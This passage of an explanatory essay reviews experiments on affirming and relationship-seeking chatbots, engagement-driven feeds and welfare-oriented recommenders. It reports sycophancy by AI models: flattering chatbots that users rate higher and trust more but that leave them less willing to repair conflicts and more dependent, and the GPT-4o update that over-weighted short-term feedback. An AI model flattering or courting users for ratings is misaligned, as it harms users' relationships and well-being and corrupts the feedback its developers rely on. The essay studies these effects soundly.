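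The lower satisfaction is also hard to interpret. A woman may rate her friends lower because an endlessly patient chatbot has given her an unreasonable standard, or because it has made her notice that they never listen. The data suggest that participants were comparing people with the chatbot in some way. Those with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the affirming chatbot the gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign, after a single conversation, that the chatbot had turned participants against the people they were arguing with.

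An earlier set of experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), did find an effect on conflicts. People who discussed a conflict with a flattering model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again than people who had a less flattering one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the flattering model's answers mentioned the other person less often. An unrepaired conflict is bad for the other person too, and the user's ratings wouldn't measure that harm.

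### A month with a chatbot that wants to be friends

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied warmth instead of agreement. They altered a language model's internal activity by an adjustable amount, which let them produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They then assigned 2,028 British adults at random to one version each, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one:

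| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, out of 100 | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was, out of 100 | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was, out of 100 | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended, out of 100 | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, out of 100 | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

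People liked the friendlier versions more and grew more attached to them, but were no healthier. The estimated effect on emotional health is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. A benefit the size of that from six weeks without Facebook would fall just outside that interval, though the two studies used different measures.

In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people found the friendlier versions less engaging than they had at first and the colder ones more so. Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, so they measure the appeal of a friendly manner when it is highest.

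Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting more of it. About 23% of participants became more attached to their chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that giving 23 people a friendlier version instead of a colder one leads one more of them to show this pattern. Continued use by such a person is poor evidence that they enjoy the chatbot, let alone that they benefit from it.

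These results don't show that friendly chatbots damage most people's health, because they come from comparing warmer chatbots with colder ones, and both could have helped or harmed their users equally. Talking about emotions rather than politics left people in slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than a separate group who had only one conversation, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm, although this comparison was not randomised.

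A survey of people who already use companion chatbots is more worrying but less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of Character.AI for companionship predicts lower well-being about a year later, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users who answered the first survey answered the second, though the analysis corrects for this dropout. The users also chose for themselves whether to use a companion, and those who were becoming lonelier may have turned to one for that reason.

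### The case for trusting users' choices

The studies so far concern products that researchers already suspected of exploiting their users. In other settings, systems that learn from people's choices seem to do a lot of good. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues on personalised product rankings. Consumers gained substantially from personalised rankings compared with seeing the same list of bestsellers as everyone else, though some gained much more than others.

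Donnelly and colleagues measured these gains as consumer surplus, which assumes that shoppers benefit from what they choose. That assumption is usually safe for someone buying a lamp or lunch. The experiments on flattery give us no reason to doubt that a shopper gains from finding the right lamp on the first page.

Defenders of choice can also question the measures that conflict with it. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety leaves out much that people care about. The people who left Facebook in 2018 were happier but knew less about the news, and someone might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to stay well informed or to see photographs of their grandchildren. If so, their decision to stay on Facebook is better evidence of their welfare than their mood is.

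This argument shows that a small gain in mood can't settle whether people are better off without Facebook, but it doesn't explain all of the evidence. After four weeks away, participants in the 2018 experiment had experienced life with and without Facebook, and they valued it less than they had before. Their later choices were consistent with the survey of their mood. Bursztyn's students could also count news and photographs in Instagram's favour, but nearly half of the Instagram users among them still wanted everyone to leave it.

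Users' ratings of chatbots were not always misleading either. Kirk's participants found the friendlier versions more likeable but no more helpful, and this judgement stayed stable all month. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, the affirming chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for information and practical advice. People can apparently distinguish pleasant company from useful advice when asked about each separately, but a single thumbs-up rating combines the two.

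### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement is a poor guide, a company could ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested this on the tweets they had collected. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly 20 that person had rated. The resulting feed contained less anger than Twitter's own selection and made readers happier.

It also contained less political hostility, but nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The test was narrow because it offered a choice between only 20 tweets, and people might welcome civil tweets from opponents if there were more of them. Still, people's stated preferences can be as partisan as their clicks.

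People may also say what sounds respectable. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To make respectable answers less tempting, they asked participants to design a news feed for an imaginary person instead of for themselves. Participants considered their feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one that maximised engagement. The study helps show how people explain the conflict between what they say they want and what they engage with, but it can't show how common that conflict is, because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't have it. Participants also didn't have to use the feeds they designed.

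Rating posts one at a time is tedious, so Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked users about their general values instead. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes achievement, caring and pleasure. A language model identified which values each post expressed, and the system then ranked each user's Twitter feed by the weights that user had given the values. The new order was almost unrelated to the original. Their similarity averaged 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

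In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could tell the feed that reflected their values from Twitter's, although this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. The system therefore roughly follows users' instructions, but the experiments did not test whether anyone was better off after a month of reading the feed it produced.

### Inferring motives and waiting for later judgements

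Some people can't say what they need even when asked, so in *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer it from a long record of behaviour. In their example, a student has a chatbot do her homework. An assistant that learned only from this behaviour would offer to do more of her homework. If it connected this with her overdue assignments, her crowded calendar and her questions about research, it might infer that she wants to learn but has taken on too much, and suggest protecting some time for study.

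Zhao and colleagues built an assistant on this principle and let it observe 12 people's computers for at least four days. Participants judged that the proposed actions based on inferred motives met their underlying needs significantly better and were just as useful in the short term. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small, and participants rated proposed actions rather than their results. The method also depends on the language model's assumptions about why people do things. A student who had lost interest in the course might leave much the same record but would not want a calendar full of study.

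Uğurel and Yabe propose that a system should sometimes recommend nothing. Before suggesting a restaurant across town, it would estimate the chance that the meal will be worth the journey, and make no suggestion if the chance is too low. A second version of the rule compares the restaurant with the best place the user could have gone instead. They tested both rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone without the recommendation. The researchers decided what makes each simulated traveller better off, so the tests can't show whether a real system would correctly estimate what makes its users better off.

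A simpler remedy is to ask for the same rating later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Kirk's experiment gives some idea of how much this would help. A developer who waited until the twentieth conversation would have found the friendlier chatbots ahead by four points instead of 11. The developer would still have chosen them, even though a month of using them had not measurably improved users' health.
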